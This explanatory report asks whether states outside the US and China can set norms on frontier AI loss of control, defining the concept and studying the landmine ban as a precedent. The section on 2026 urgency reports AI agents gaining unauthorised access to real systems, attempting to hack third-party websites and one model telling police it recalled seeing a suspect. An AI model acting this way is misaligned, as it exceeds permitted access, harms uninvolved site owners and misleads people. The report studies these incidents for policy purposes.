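# Can states lagging in frontier AI lead effective norms on loss of control?

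## Loss of control, lagging states and norms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions or operating a web browser, while older systems did one thing each. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, but people use AI in nearly 150 countries, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). The governments of those countries have an interest in how a few foreign companies test, release and supervise their models, but little direct authority over how they do so.

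Frontier AI is awkward to define in law because the frontier keeps moving. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the part of general-purpose AI that performs at or near the state of the art. Legislators who need a fixed threshold tend to base it on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, while the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10^25. A fixed threshold gives developers and regulators certainty, but as training runs grow, it takes in models that are no longer near the frontier.

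### What loss of control means

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. It differs from misuse, in which the system follows the instructions of someone who intends harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam messages. It also differs from an ordinary malfunction, as when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) deletes the wrong files but its operator can switch it off and restore a backup.

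These categories can overlap. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) class loss of control as a type of malfunction, but point out that a person could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, in which case misuse would be the cause. They distinguish loss of control from everyday unreliability, which they also class as a malfunction, by its severity, since regaining control is extremely costly or impossible in the scenarios they consider.

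Official definitions disagree on exactly this point. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, speaks of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and leaves open whether they get it back. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted only cases with no clear path to recovery. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature, found no agreed definition and proposed a scale instead. They rank events by how badly they affect people, and how many, and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm:

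- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction.

The word "readily" in the definition above puts the threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control.

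People can also lose control of AI without any system resisting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. Anyone drafting an international rule has to choose which kind to address. A duty on developers to keep a working off-switch addresses the active kind, but it does much less about a ministry or bank that relies on AI decisions so heavily that nobody there is willing to use the switch.

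Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: a system has the capabilities to undermine control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it with the access and permissions to do damage. Experts who accept these conditions still disagree about how likely the outcome is, with some calling it implausible and others taking extinction seriously. In February 2026 the same team judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. Developers have released considerably stronger models since. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a sceptical review from October 2026, still found loss of control scenarios only weakly plausible, but recommended continued monitoring because the component abilities matter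 more as models gain autonomy. A government can therefore support disclosure rules without believing that catastrophe is likely.

### Who leads, and by how much

The clearest measure of the gap is compute, the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and about 18% to all other states, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The American share is still rising, and was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch data. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of its chips are less powerful, in part because of US export controls. Liang (2026) reported in August, in *US dominates world's largest AI data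 centers*, that three of the 60 largest AI data centres operating or under construction are in China.

The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Private investment that year was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. As of November 2026, an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, has the highest score on Epoch's index of model capabilities.

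The two leading states are far from equal, and on compute alone China looks closer to the rest of the world than to the United States. It counts as a leader because its companies use the chips they have to build models close to the frontier. They release these models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them at very low cost. Rules that changed only American companies' behaviour would leave those models available.

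In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) treat the episode as a reminder that much of the world depends on Washington for access to frontier AI. They describe governments that fear missing the benefits of advanced AI while still suffering the worst of its harms. Such governments want restraint from the same companies whose products they want to keep buying, which weakens their bargaining position.

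### Lagging states, middle powers and states without nuclear weapons

A lagging state is any state other than the United States and China, including those with capable AI firms that trail the frontier. A middle power is a lagging state with enough wealth, diplomatic standing or industrial weight to organise other states. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what "middle power" means, and writers on AI have mostly used it for the most advanced economies other than the two leaders. Schwab and colleagues do not require wealth, and define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional influence or regulation.

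The divide between states that lead and lag in frontier AI does not match the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states are lagging states.

| State | Position in frontier AI | Middle power? | Nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Lagging, with a capable developer | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Lagging, with strong public testing capacity | Yes | Yes |
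| Singapore | Lagging | Yes, despite its size | No |
| Kenya | Lagging | Disputed | No |

France is the hardest country to classify on AI. The French company Mistral AI trains and releases general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below California's threshold, so Schwab and colleagues keep France among the middle powers. France has the highest score in their sample, 8.15, on a composite of economic weight, defence, resources and computing infrastructure, diplomacy, institutions and participation in AI governance. The United Kingdom is home to much of Google DeepMind, but an American company owns the laboratory. The British government does run the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

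Singapore is small and rich, and more than half of its working-age population uses AI tools. Kenya scores lowest in the sample, at 3.42, and a definition based on economic advancement would leave it out. Schwab and colleagues include Kenya because it, like Nigeria, is drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers that they found.

Some states that lag in frontier AI have nuclear weapons, which matters a good deal for coalition building. France and Britain oppose a ban on nuclear weapons because they have their own, but in frontier AI they are, like Kenya and Singapore, exposed to systems that companies elsewhere control. Diplomats therefore cannot assume that the coalition that supported a nuclear ban will also suit AI. The AI groups are also less stable, since one successful training run by Mistral could move France into the leading group.

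### Norms, and the documents that carry them

A norm is a shared expectation about what actors ought to do, whether or not it is law. The usual sign of a norm is that those who break it hide the act, deny it or offer an excuse, and others feel entitled to criticise them.

A treaty is an agreement that legally binds the states that join it. A voluntary pledge is a promise without legal force, and its maker can usually abandon it at will. For instance, twelve AI companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A technical standard sets out how to do or measure something. One example is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which specifies how AI agents connect to outside tools. A company that chose a different protocol would face some inconvenience but no criticism.

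States could write into a treaty that people must be able to shut an AI system down, companies could pledge to honour this, and engineers could define a test for it, yet the expectation might still not take hold. It might also take hold before any of them acted. Domestic rules show this kind of mismatch, with governments taking up the vocabulary of AI safety much faster than they have imposed obligations. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions and found that sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risk, testing and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required a model developer to have its model evaluated.

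Two types of norm are at issue for frontier AI. A control norm requires that AI systems stay under human direction and that people can stop them. A transparency norm requires developers to disclose capabilities, test results and serious incidents, or to admit outside evaluators. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement that Norway and Finland launched in September, includes both. Its signatories declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (a control norm) and ask governments to share reports of serious safety incidents (a transparency norm). Outsiders can generally detect a breach of the transparency norm more easily, because a hidden incident may be discovered. It is much harder for them to judge whether a company could stop its most capable model, and nearly impossible without the information that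 transparency norms are meant to provide.

### Why the subject gained urgency in 2026

Concern about losing control of machines goes back to Alan Turing and other founders of computing. World leaders took it up in 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to Bengio and colleagues, the summit's declaration named issues of control among the risks of frontier AI. The subject became more urgent in 2026, when AI agents took unauthorised actions against real systems and people. In July the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of such behaviour during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen events in ten evaluation runs. Some of Anthropic's most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). This happened partly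 because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its Claude models on outside websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The White House responded by directing AI firms to secure their systems, and Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. OpenAI had also disclosed unintended actions by its models in 2026, and the incidents at the two companies included attempts to hack third-party websites.

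None of these events was a loss of control as defined above. People found out and stopped the behaviour, so the events would count as deviations on Apollo Research's scale. They might qualify under some broader definitions, such as the one in a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, which includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The incidents became a diplomatic matter less because of their severity than because the owners of the websites had no part in the tests and the public learned of many of the incidents only when the companies chose to publish. The signatories of the September statement cited earlier episodes of this kind as a reason to act.

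Lagging states have tried before to set rules for technologies that stronger states would not give up. The Mine Ban Treaty (Ottawa Convention) of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. The Cluster Munitions Convention of 2008 bans most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions over an area. The Nuclear Ban Treaty (formally the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons) of 2017 bans nuclear weapons. The United States and China have joined none of them. The question is whether states that do not build the most capable AI can still set norms on control and transparency that change what the leading developers do, and whether the ways these treaties influenced governments, armies and manufacturers could also work on AI companies.

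## How to tell whether a norm works without the leading powers

A government leads a norm by drafting a text, finding partners and persuading other states to sign, but the norm is effective only when somebody behaves differently because of it. Lagging states have shown that they can lead. Erickson's *Changing History?* reports that 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997, after talks that China avoided and the United States and Russia attended only as observers. Establishing whether any army changed its conduct as a result requires evidence beyond the signatures.

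In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) look for signs of a norm in the justifications governments offer, and deliberately measure behaviour separately. A researcher who took compliance as proof that a norm exists could not then test whether the norm had caused the compliance.

### Four tests of effect

A norm can have an effect by gaining members or by changing the conduct of its members, of outsiders, or of makers and financiers.

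Membership is the easiest measure to check, because treaty members are on a public list. The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 members, about four-fifths of the world's states, including Lebanon, which joined in May 2026 (The Monitor, *Preliminary Casualty Data*, 2026). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025 (Arms Control Association, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). A membership count is a weak measure, though, because a state with no weapons adds as much to it as a state with a million.

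To judge members' conduct, an observer needs to know what each state had or did before it joined and what it has since destroyed or stopped doing, preferably from records kept by someone other than the government concerned. A high rate of compliance is not enough to show that a norm has changed what states do. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member hears equally few wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its music budget, and concludes that the cuts did no harm. But the orchestras in that district, with fewer rehearsals, may have chosen easier pieces. States likewise tend to choose treaties they can keep. Both sides could comply fully with SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, while the number of nuclear weapons grew by 50–70%.

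When the leading powers reject a norm, the conduct of states outside it matters most, but it is harder to document than that of members. These states do not have to report to members, so observers have to rely on military budgets, export records, training manuals and independent investigations of where armies used a weapon. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), produced by a civil-society research programme, records extensive mine use by Myanmar and Russia, which are both outside the Mine Ban Treaty.

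A norm's effect on makers and financiers needs a separate test, because a company can stop making a product while its government still defends the right to own it. The evidence is in company reports, order books and the lending rules of banks and pension funds. It should include the company's reasons for stopping, since a manufacturer may stop only because it has run out of orders. This test matters more for frontier AI than it did for mines, because companies make most of the decisions that a norm on loss of control would govern.

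The four tests leave out the number of victims because it can rise even while most governments keep to the ban. It depends partly on how many wars are under way and on mines that armies laid years ago. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" with strong views about proper conduct try to win over governments. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. States join quickly, often without domestic pressure, because they want to look legitimate,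 to belong, or to be well thought of. The last stage is internalisation, when states follow the norm without debating it. For example, few people now argue about whether medical staff should have immunity in war.

Women's suffrage spread slowly at first, then quickly. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. From cases like this, Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before one-third of all states have adopted it, which today would mean about 64 of the UN's 193 members. They call the estimate tentative because nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when. The landmine ban had about 60 supporters in May 1997, seven months before the signing. Many norms never tip. The international temperance campaign failed, although many of its organisers also campaigned against slavery and for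 women's suffrage.

It also matters which states join. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A state that neither made nor used mines was not critical to the landmine ban, but France and Britain produced them, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty may have helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. However, the critical states do not all have to agree, since the norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

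That last observation is encouraging for anyone who wants to proceed without the great powers, but it applies only when some critical states accept the norm and others refuse. If they all refuse, the norm cannot achieve its purpose for the time being, by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition. It could still pass the one-third mark, because states with nothing to give up can join easily. Membership would then cascade without changing the conduct that the norm was meant to stop. Organisers could try to win over one or two of the refusers, but this is difficult when there are very few to choose from, as in frontier AI, where two states host nearly all the leading developers. If that fails, the norm has to influence states that never join.

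### Pressure on states that never join

Adam Bower, a scholar of international relations, has the most developed account of how a norm could work without the leading powers. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, he argues that treaties belong to a wider social system of legal and informal expectations, which puts pressure on members and non-members alike. A state doesn't have to justify using a weapon before it is banned, but once most states have written a ban into law, any argument about the weapon starts from the ban. A state that wants to keep the weapon then has to argue for an exception, which helps confirm that the ban is the normal rule.

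A state's own arguments can then restrict it. Bower calls this rhetorical entrapment in *Entrapping Gulliver*, which draws on 25 years of American landmine policy. Campaigners look for gaps between what a government says and what it does, and officials try to reduce the criticism by accepting part of the campaigners' case while still refusing to sign. A government that defends its mines because they deactivate themselves has more or less admitted that it should not use mines that stay live for decades. Such concessions lead the government to look for other technologies and to adjust its purchases and military doctrine, which leaves it with fewer options later.

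Bower also studied the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for atrocities and which the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Bower found that both the court and the mine ban had changed conduct, but to different extents. The court did less well, according to E-International Relations' *Review* of Bower's 2017 book. This may be because the court demands larger changes in what states do and intrudes further on their sovereignty. Another possible reason is that it depends on states' resources, which gives powerful states more opportunities to obstruct it, whereas the mine ban needs little from them beyond giving up a weapon. Even so, some states outside the ban have promoted alternative legal rules that would limit when they may use mines without requiring them to give mines up.

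Bower also considered what would have happened if the great powers had supported the two treaties, and concluded that going ahead without their support had not, on balance, done harm. This is a more modest claim than saying the treaties changed the great powers' conduct. It could be true only because the great powers would have demanded a weaker text in return for their support.

### The realist objection

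Realists hold that states act on power and interest, and that strong states disregard rules that get in their way. On this view, a state that follows a ban without joining it had little use for the weapon. Landmines seem to fit this account. A 1996 Red Cross study found that they generally had little or no effect on the outcome of conflicts, according to Good Authority's *The Trump administration approved the U.S. use of land mines* (2020). Erickson thinks the large states that opposed the landmine treaty did not try harder to block it because mines had low strategic value and the treaty was popular. In later negotiations on other weapons, sceptical states weakened the texts or developed technology that got round them.

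Downs and colleagues use game theory to generalize the point about cost. They model two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The agreement holds only if each country expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain by cheating. In their example, where each country values a gain in the next period at 95% of the same gain now, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

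The history they review mostly supports the same conclusion. They describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms control agreement states had ever made, and the most violated. The United States, Japan and Italy all built ships that exceeded their permitted or announced size. In the 1990s, governments accepted stricter world trade rules along with a system that made it much easier to authorise retaliation.

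The model deals with states that have signed an agreement. It should apply more strongly to states that have promised nothing, particularly when those who want restraint are too weak to punish a great power. A realist can therefore accept that outsiders often comply with a ban and still expect them to stop when the weapon becomes valuable.

One reply comes from legal scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who found that states keep most of their agreements with little threat of punishment, and that breaches often come from unclear texts or a lack of administrative capacity. Downs and colleagues answer that we would see the same thing if states mostly made easy agreements. Bower's work suggests a better reply, that the difficulty of giving up a weapon can change. If criticism leads an army to pay for substitutes, the weapon will be easy to abandon ten years later, partly because of the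 norm.

### Would they have stopped anyway?

The counterfactual problem is that nobody can observe the same state over the same years with and without a treaty. In *Treaty in Detail*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) says international pressure led most states outside the mine ban treaty to stop using, making and transferring mines. Investigators can confirm that a state stopped, but not that pressure was the reason, because it might have stopped anyway if its generals had lost interest in mines. The same doubt applies to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the reductions came before states ratified it, and researchers cited by Downs and colleagues concluded that polluters had been ready to make them voluntarily.

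Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when states signed or a projection of the earlier trend as a rough baseline. Both fail if the state itself changes. The START agreement of 1991 cut the nuclear warheads it covered by 40%, but the Soviet Union collapsed that year, so the cut is a poor measure of the treaty's effect. Downs and colleagues compare using it that way to measuring NATO's achievement by the difference between Germany's behaviour during the Second World War and after it.

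How a state justifies itself can help show whether a norm is influencing it or it is indifferent to the weapon. Finnemore and Sikkink count the American explanations for keeping mines in Korea as evidence that a norm existed. Excuses are easy to make, though, so they show that a government has noticed the norm but not that it has changed its conduct. If the exceptions a government claims become narrower over time, that is stronger evidence of the norm's influence.

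The sacrifices a state makes to follow a norm are stronger evidence. A state gives up almost nothing by scrapping expired weapons. But it is hard to explain why a state indifferent to the norm would retire working weapons early, pay for substitutes or give up a useful military option.

The best evidence comes from conduct under pressure, such as a war, a rival's use of the weapon or the arrival of a government that dislikes the rule. That pressure must make the weapon attractive. Just Security's *Undermining Norms* (2021) found no sign of new use or purchases after Washington loosened its landmine rules in 2020. By November 2024, however, campaigners were protesting against an American decision to transfer mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025).

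### An invented example

The following treaty and all its numbers are invented. The world has 200 states and 10,000 weapons of a certain type. A treaty bans the weapon, and 160 states (80%) join. Only ten of them own the weapon, and they hold 500 in total, so the treaty covers 5% of the world's stock. Before the treaty, those ten states together were scrapping 20 weapons a year, and the states that did not join were scrapping 95. All ten companies that make the weapon are in states that did not join.

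| Test | Result after ten years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gains members | 160 of 200 states have joined | Pass |
| Changes members' conduct | Members have destroyed 450 weapons; on the earlier trend they would have scrapped 200 | Pass, but for only 250 weapons |
| Changes outsiders' conduct | Outsiders' stock has fallen from 9,500 to 8,550, exactly as on the earlier trend | No effect shown |
| Changes makers' and financiers' conduct | In year ten, banks in member states stop lending to the makers; two companies with 20% of output quit and give this as the reason, but competitors take over half their orders | Partial pass |

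The treaty's supporters could truthfully say that 80% of states had joined and that the world's stock had fallen by 14%, from 10,000 to 8,600. But on the earlier trends, the stock would have fallen to 8,850 without the treaty, so the treaty accounts for 250 weapons, or 2.5% of the original stock. The companies' departure came too late to affect these figures, but it could reduce outsiders' purchases in the following years.

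The size of a weapons stockpile is also an incomplete measure of a state's conduct. Suppose that in year six the largest owner was losing a border war but kept its weapons in storage, over the public objections of its generals, because it feared condemnation abroad. The numbers in the table would be the same, but there would be much stronger evidence that the treaty had changed the conduct of a state outside it. If the owner had instead fired the weapons and declared them lawful, the treaty would have failed to restrain it.

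## Moving talks out of a blocked forum: the landmine ban

Forum change means moving negotiations from a body where any state can block a decision to one where the willing states decide. The landmine ban is the clearest case. Governments first tried to restrict mines in a forum that required everyone's agreement, and in May 1996 they agreed on rules that still let armies use most types. Less than a year and a half later, a different group of governments adopted a total ban under different rules. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), this was the first time states had agreed to completely ban a weapon already in widespread use.

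### Why the first forum produced weak rules

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. Its second protocol covers mines. CCW members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. A member that relies on mines can therefore block a ban by itself.

Campaigners persuaded France to request a review of the convention. The review began in the autumn of 1995 and ended on 3 May 1996. By then more than 40 states wanted a total ban, but decisions required consensus, so they could not outvote the states that opposed one. The amended protocol banned mines that detectors cannot find, tightened the rules on marking, recording and clearing minefields, and required many mines to destroy or deactivate themselves after a time. But armies could still lay long-lived mines inside marked and guarded areas, and states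 could delay some of the technical requirements for up to nine years.

The protocol's definition was also loose. It covered mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, so governments could argue that a mine with a second purpose fell outside it.

The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan all accepted these weak rules, an advantage the later ban lacked. Moving talks to another forum gives up that broad membership in return for a stronger text.

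### From Ottawa to Oslo

As the review closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of states that wanted a ban. The meeting took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996 with the support of fifty governments. Maresca (2009) records that the participants committed to a treaty "at the earliest possible date", which set no deadline. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited every government in his closing speech to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

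Maslen and Herby (1998) report in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the invitation surprised the governments in the room. Both were Red Cross lawyers who took part in the final negotiations, so they write as supporters of the ban. They recall that most observers thought the amended CCW protocol was the strictest agreement possible at the time. Axworthy's deadline gave governments that preferred to wait about fourteen months to influence the text, after which others would sign without them.

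The talks that followed became known as the Ottawa Process. Casey-Maslen (2010), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, calls it a freestanding negotiation, outside any UN forum. It had no standing rules or fixed membership, so the organisers could design both.

Austria circulated a first draft within weeks, borrowing from the CCW and from the 1992 treaty banning chemical weapons. The draft prohibited developing, making, stockpiling, transferring and using anti-personnel mines. It gave states one year to destroy their stocks and five years to clear their minefields. The final treaty allows four years for stocks and ten for minefields, so the negotiators compromised on the timetable but kept the ban absolute.

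In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban treaty. The resolution did not specify a forum, and several states that voted for it still opposed the Ottawa talks. Some, including the United States, preferred the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus.

Attendance grew with each of the main preparatory meetings in 1997. Representatives of 111 governments discussed the Austrian draft in Vienna in February, and 121 countries sent delegates to Bonn in April for talks on verification. Some governments there wanted detailed inspections like those in arms control agreements. Others saw the ban as part of humanitarian law, where a clear prohibition mattered more than a way to check compliance. The Red Cross favoured independent investigation of suspected use, but urged governments not to let verification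 delay the ban. It pointed out that most states had observed the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, even though that ban had no verification system and two major powers had voted against it.

Organisers also held regional conferences, particularly for countries with large minefields. In May, 25 African governments committed themselves to signing.

In June, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration that a treaty must include a comprehensive ban. Only states that endorsed the declaration could vote at the final negotiations, which Norway hosted in Oslo from 1 September. Other states could attend only as observers, alongside the Red Cross and the campaigners. A government that wanted a weaker treaty therefore had to publicly support a comprehensive ban before it could vote on the wording.

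The Oslo rules allowed a two-thirds majority to decide whenever consensus failed. If all 97 signatories of the Brussels declaration had voted on a proposed exception, 65 could have adopted it and 33 could have stopped it. Under CCW rules a single state could have held up the whole treaty until it got its exception.

The chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, finished the work in less than the three weeks allotted. Maslen and Herby credit Selebi's skill and the press attention after Diana, Princess of Wales, a prominent opponent of mines, died the day before the conference opened.

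### The exceptions the United States wanted

The United States had attended the earlier meetings as an observer, but at Oslo it made proposals. One would have exempted activities in support of a United Nations command where such a command had concluded an armistice. In practice that meant Korea, where American and South Korean forces relied on minefields to slow an attack from the North. Another would have exempted anti-personnel mines packed into the same weapon as anti-tank mines to keep soldiers from disabling the anti-tank mines. Delegates also discussed letting any state postpone its obligations for a transition period, but the United States did not think the version on offer was enough.

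The other delegations discussed the Korean exception at great length and refused it. They also refused an unnamed state's request to use mines temporarily "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", because they believed such an exception would undermine the entire treaty. The same reasoning applies to Korea. If one tense border justified mines, governments with other tense borders could ask for the same exception, and those governments are the most likely to use mines. Australia's proposal to exempt mines that could harm only combatants also failed, partly because nobody believed such mines existed.

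Despite these refusals, the negotiators still made concessions. They removed the word "primarily" from the definition, but they exempted anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. Germany and more than 20 other delegations had already insisted in the CCW talks that the definition excluded these mines. When Canada ratified the treaty, it declared that its soldiers would not break the ban on assisting others by taking part in UN operations with a state that used mines. Willing states also protect their own weapons and alliances when they write the rules. The United States won fewer concessions because the others could adopt a treaty without it.

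The United States withdrew its proposals on 17 September, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day. At the signing in Ottawa that December, Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratified it. The treaty required ratification by any 40 states, followed by a wait of about six months, and entered into force on 1 March 1999.

The landmine ban could enter into force once any 40 states ratified it, and the freedom to count any state mattered more than the number. The nuclear test ban treaty also moved out of a blocked forum. India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, where a majority adopted it. But the text required ratification by 44 named states, including India, and the treaty has never entered into force. States gain little by leaving a blocked forum if the new agreement still lets one state block it.

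### The campaign and the burden of proof

Six organisations from the United States, Britain, France and Germany founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. They included Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group (MAG) and charities that treated the injured. Their staff had seen the harm mines did in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan, and concluded that clearing them would not be enough. The simplest mines cost about three dollars and took minutes to lay, while clearing them was slow, dangerous and expensive.

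The Red Cross called for a ban in February 1994. Its surgeons operated on mine victims and its lawyers had helped write earlier laws of war, so defence ministries that might have ignored a protest group took its opinions seriously. During the treaty talks it advised governments on definitions and helped persuade them to drop the word "primarily".

The failed CCW review was useful to both organisations. *Anti-personnel landmines*, part of Nonproliferation eLearning's online course on arms control, explains that the review gave campaigners access to delegates and let them build relationships with officials. Some of those officials' governments later ran the Ottawa Process.

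Richard Price, a political scientist, argued in a 1998 study that the campaign succeeded largely by shifting the burden of proof. An army can normally keep a weapon until its critics show that it is unacceptable. The campaigners first collected figures on deaths, amputations and abandoned farmland. They then tied mines to a rule that governments already accepted, that soldiers must distinguish between combatants and civilians. Mines cannot make that distinction, and they stay active for decades after a war. The campaigners then asked governments to justify keeping them.

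Governments also now had to show that mines were indispensable to their armies, where before it had been enough to show that they were useful. This was much harder than showing that a minefield slows an attacker, because an army had to rule out every combination of patrols, fences, sensors and anti-vehicle mines that might do the job at an acceptable cost.

The shift does not carry over automatically from one weapon to the next. Duck of Minerva's *Reversing the Burden of Proof* (2012) describes it as a tactic within particular campaigns, rather than a general principle that weapons need justification. Mine campaigners had unusually persuasive evidence, since the victims were numerous, visible and often children, and survivors could speak to diplomats in person. The recent end of the Cold War also helped, because Western governments felt safer than they had for decades and small states could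 disagree with the great powers at less risk. The tactic works only on governments that feel they have to answer. Myanmar's army, by contrast, has used mines every year since campaigners began publishing annual reports in 1999.

### What the treaty changed

Most of the evidence on the treaty's effects comes from *Landmine Monitor*, the ICBL's own annual report. Its researchers have no right to inspect anything and rely on public information, government reports and a network of contributors. They want the ban to succeed and so might overstate its success, but their reports name treaty members that break the rules and report bad years prominently.

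The treaty easily meets the membership test, even after five withdrawals, but the 35 or so states still outside it include Russia, India and Pakistan as well as the United States and China.

The strongest evidence is members' conduct. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 94 members have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009) gives an estimate of between 100 and 200 million mines stockpiled worldwide at the time of signing, held by more than 100 governments. Members have therefore destroyed the equivalent of between 28% and 55% of the original total. Some of these mines were old and would have been scrapped anyway, and nobody knows how many. Even so, the treaty covered a substantial share of the weapons and gave governments a four-year deadline they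 would not otherwise have had.

Compliance is incomplete. Greece was due to destroy its stockpile of mines by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but neither had finished as of late 2025. By then 31 members had cleared their minefields, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), but most of those with mines left to clear had been working on it for twenty years or more. The 2026 report found that Ukraine had also used mines in its war with Russia.

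States outside the treaty have a mixed record. Besides Ukraine, the latest report found new use by the governments of Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, none of which has joined the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists these four along with twelve countries where armed groups laid mines. That leaves about 30 governments outside the treaty with no recorded recent use, although many of them have had no war in which to use mines. The trade in mines had almost entirely stopped by the mid-1990s, including among states that never joined, and it stayed that way for nearly three decades.

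More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines. In 2025 the Monitor's list of producers had 12 names, all outside the treaty:

- India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines.
- Armenia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Vietnam were not known to be producing, but had not promised to stop for good.

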